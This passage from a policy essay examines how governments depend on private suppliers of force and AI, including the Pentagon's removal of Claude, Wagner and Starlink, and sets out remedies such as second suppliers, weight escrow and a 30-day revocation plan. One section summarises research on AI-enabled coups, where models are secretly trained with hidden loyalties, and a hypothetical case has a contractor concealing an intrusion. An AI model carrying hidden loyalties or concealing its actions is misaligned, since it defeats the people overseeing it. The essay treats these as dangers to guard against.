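The six-month deadline passed in late August. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the president's order and ten days after an appeals court had upheld the company's supply-chain designation, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael had a reason to describe the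 change as nearly complete, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. An outsider could settle the disagreement only with a list of every system that used Claude and the date each one stopped.

A state can also lose the knowledge it would need to take over a company's work. Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* reports that SpaceX, not American military staff, operates the Starlink satellites that connect US troops. In April the military hired Shield AI to fly surveillance drones that the company owns. A former senior defence official defended such arrangements by saying that the people who built these tools are the ones who know how they work. That is a good reason to hire them, but the longer officials leave the work to contractors, the fewer officials will know how to do it.

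The company's staff keep their skills after it loses its authority. The American company CyberPoint had US licences to help the United Arab Emirates with cyber operations. In 2016 some of its staff moved to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, and went on hacking without the licences they needed. Three of them, all former American intelligence or military personnel, agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges.

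### Avant's three kinds of control

The political scientist Deborah Avant distinguishes three kinds of control over force in *The Market for Force* (2005). Functional control is the ability to use force effectively in the state's interest. Political control concerns who decides when and how to use it, and social control concerns whether its use respects wider values such as human rights. Outsourcing can improve one of these while weakening another.

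Claude improved the Pentagon's functional control because analysts could sort far more information with it. It weakened political control, because an order from the president took seven months to carry out. The effect on social control is harder to judge. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance may have protected a value that many Americans hold, even though it took a decision away from elected officials. An agency that measures only a contractor's performance will miss the effects on political and social control.

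### Wagner

Wagner was a Russian private army run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. From 2014 it fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and for years Moscow denied any connection with it. Russian law did not recognise such companies, so Wagner had no licence that the state could revoke. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it recruited prisoners, and by the end of that year American officials estimated that it had about 50,000 personnel there.

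On 10 June 2023 the Russian Defence Ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. This would have ended Prigozhin's independence, and he refused. On 23 June he began a mutiny. His men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and drove most of the way to Moscow before he accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. American officials thought somebody had probably caused an explosion on board, and the Kremlin denied responsibility.

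President Putin said afterwards that the state had fully funded Wagner. The funding gave Russia an effective force but did not secure the fighters' obedience. The ministry had also given Wagner's leader, an armed rival, three weeks' notice that it meant to take his army away. He was easier to replace than his fighters, and the ministry later absorbed many of them, along with much of Wagner's work in Africa.

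An AI developer has no soldiers, and its data centres depend on electricity and are in buildings that the police can enter. Its leverage comes mostly from being able to stop work. It would be more like a company with its own soldiers if it ran armed drones or hacking agents that accepted orders only from its staff.

### Starlink

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the first weeks of the invasion. Ukraine does not own the satellites or regulate the company.

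People still dispute some of SpaceX's decisions about coverage. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, that Musk had ordered coverage off near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there and that he had refused a request to switch it on, and Isaacson accepted the correction. Even on Musk's account, a private individual decided whether an ally of the United States could carry out an attack. In 2025 three unnamed people told Reuters that Musk had ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. SpaceX's president also said in 2023 that the company had limited the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

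An AI developer has the same leverage if the military reaches its model through the developer's servers, but much less if the military runs a fixed copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude. An AI model can also be replaced faster than Starlink, because a rival to Starlink needs rockets and thousands of satellites, whereas open AI models trail the best ones by only months. But an AI customer may soon want a newer model, so it can become dependent on its supplier again with each release.

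### What the state can do about dependence

A second supplier is usually the best protection. It needs no new law, and American procurement law lets an agency exclude a dominant supplier from a competition to maintain another source. The agency does have to pay for a second set of approvals, integrations and training. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it must revoke the first supplier's authority, each day of delay costs $500,000, and a working second supplier cuts the delay from 220 days to 20. The second supplier then saves an average of 0.1 × 200 × $500,000, or $10 million, a year, so it is worth paying up to that amount for it. It has to do some of the real work all the time, or its staff and approvals will not be ready. The two suppliers should also not share a point of failure. The Pentagon now uses several models, but if they all reach analysts through Palantir's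 Maven system, it still depends on Palantir.

The agency could instead have a third party hold a copy of the model's weights in escrow and release it to the agency if the supplier fails. The legal basis for this is the contract with the supplier. The weights are of little use without the software and computers to run them, the settings around the model, and engineers who understand it. The agency should therefore check several times a year that it can get the escrowed copy working. Escrow also increases the risk of theft, because it creates another copy of the weights.

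**Step-in rights** let a customer temporarily take over a service, using the supplier's staff and equipment. Britain did something similar in 2018, when the private operator of the East Coast railway could no longer afford to run it. A public company took over and kept the trains running with most of the same staff. A contract can give an agency this right over an AI service, but the engineers may resign, and the computers may belong to a cloud company that never agreed to this. The agency therefore also needs the cloud company to sign, and it needs a few officials who have practised running the system.

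If a supplier refuses to keep working during the change, the president may be able to compel it under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The government regularly uses the Act to put its orders ahead of other customers'. The Act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts and allocate their services on conditions he sets, but Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) describes these powers as largely untested. If the government wanted an existing model without the supplier's contractual limits, Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government. Forcing a company to retrain its model, however, looks more like demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow, and could violate the company's freedom of speech. Joel Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection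 Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, says that nobody has used the Act to compel a product that its maker considers unsafe.

The last extension that Rozenshtein describes kept the Act's powers in force only until the end of September 2026. In October Trump invoked its funding provisions to support fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. This suggests the Act is still in force, but an agency should check the expiry date before relying on it. Compelling the company is also a poor remedy when the agency is revoking its authority because it no longer trusts the company, since the same people would still be running the system.

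For the most dangerous systems, the state could own the model and the data centre and hire a company only to manage them. The United States runs its nuclear weapons laboratories this way. When a new contractor took over Los Alamos in 2018, the buildings, the materials and most of the staff stayed. Congress would have to pay for the computers and for salaries that compete with the developers'. This option suits a model built for attack better than a general-purpose model that millions of people use.

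The most drastic option would be to nationalise the whole developer. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation, which would be very large for a leading AI developer. The government would own the model weights and the offices, but it could not stop the engineers from leaving.

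### When nobody is left to refuse

Several of these measures would put powerful AI in the hands of whoever controls the government, who may be a greater danger than the company. In the past, a ruler who wanted to seize power or crush opponents needed many people to help, and some of them could refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million, and any of them could have leaked a file or worked slowly.

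Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials once AI systems can do their work. A head of state might insist on military systems that obey him personally. The head or an employee of an AI company might secretly train a model to serve him, and that model might build the same loyalty into later models it helped to develop. A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack while everyone else had weaker tools.

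The argument depends on AI replacing people in the jobs that coercion requires. That is still some way off for physical force. In March Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military's version of Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Amodei's warning about profiles built from bulk records suggests that AI is much closer to replacing people in surveillance. A government might then need far fewer people to decide whom to arrest, though it would still need people to make the arrests.

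A sceptic can reply that human refusal was never reliable. Most secret policemen did as they were told, and officials sometimes obstruct proper orders. Some of the staff who delayed the removal of Claude simply preferred it to the alternatives. But the same reluctance could protect people if staff were ordered to compile files on protesters. If a state removes every source of delay to make revocation easier, officials will also find it harder to resist orders they ought to resist.

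Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties. A rule requiring such refusals would be easier to defend if a legislature had approved it than if a developer had written it alone. It could, for instance, forbid a model to help detain legislators without a court order. But whoever controls the weights can train the refusal away, so the rule works only while no single person controls them.

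Stopping a system should therefore require fewer people than taking it over. One official could suspend a company's operations immediately. Releasing the weights from escrow could require three of five keys, held by the agency, the developer, a court and two legislative committees led by different parties. Collecting the keys would be slow in an emergency, but the second supplier could fill in during the delay. The law could also require a named person to approve each coercive act, such as an arrest, and protect her job if she refuses an order she reasonably believes to be unlawful.

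Companies need similar limits. No chief executive should be able to change a model's training instructions alone, and employees who discover a hidden loyalty in a model need an outside body they can report it to. This protects them little if they can report only to the official who wants the system.

### The first 30 days of a revocation

Suppose an agency relies on one company for most of its cyber operations. The company's agents run partly on its own servers and partly on a government network. An inspector discovers that the company hid an intrusion into a bystander's system, and the head of the agency withdraws the company's authority.

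| Day | What the agency does | What a reviewer should see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops new operations, brings running agents to a safe halt, then cancels the company's passwords. Orders the company and the model's developer to keep all records. Tells the bystander. | Network records with no further traffic from the agents |
| 2 | Gives the company written reasons and warns other agencies that rely on its work. | Dated letters |
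| 3 | Moves urgent work to the second supplier or to officials, and suspends the rest. | A named official for every open operation |
| 4–7 | Removes the company's tools from the machines it entered. Recovers target lists, copied files and the exact version of the model. | A count that matches the approval records |
| 8–10 | Hears the company's reply and reports to the legislature. | The reply, and the agency's answer to it |
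| 11–14 | Runs the replacement model on closed cases and teaches users where its mistakes differ. | Error rates for both models |
| 15–20 | Searches subcontractors and cloud accounts for remaining copies. Reminds departing staff of their legal duties, and offers jobs to those it needs. | A signed statement from each subcontractor |
| 21–25 | Has an outside team try the old passwords and look for hidden access. | The team's own report |
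| 26–29 | Lists every system that still depends on the company, with a date for its removal. | No system without a date |
| 30 | Decides whether to restore the company's authority or end it for good, and publishes the reasons that secrecy allows. | A decision by someone who did not hire the company |

The order of steps on the first day depends on why the agency is revoking authority. If the company has only been careless, halting the agents before cancelling the passwords lets the agents remove their tools from other people's machines. If officials suspect sabotage, they should cut off access at once and accept that some tools will be left behind. Users need particular care in the second week. Kahn fears that people used to Claude's mistakes will keep checking for those and miss the new model's.

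The Pentagon could not have completed day 3 in February, because it had no second model on its classified networks. It also decided to remove Anthropic before ordering contractors to report how much they relied on the company. An agency can find such gaps earlier by disconnecting its main supplier for one working day each year, with the supplier's staff out of the room. If urgent work stops, the agency should fix the problem before it renews the contract, while it can still bargain over the terms.
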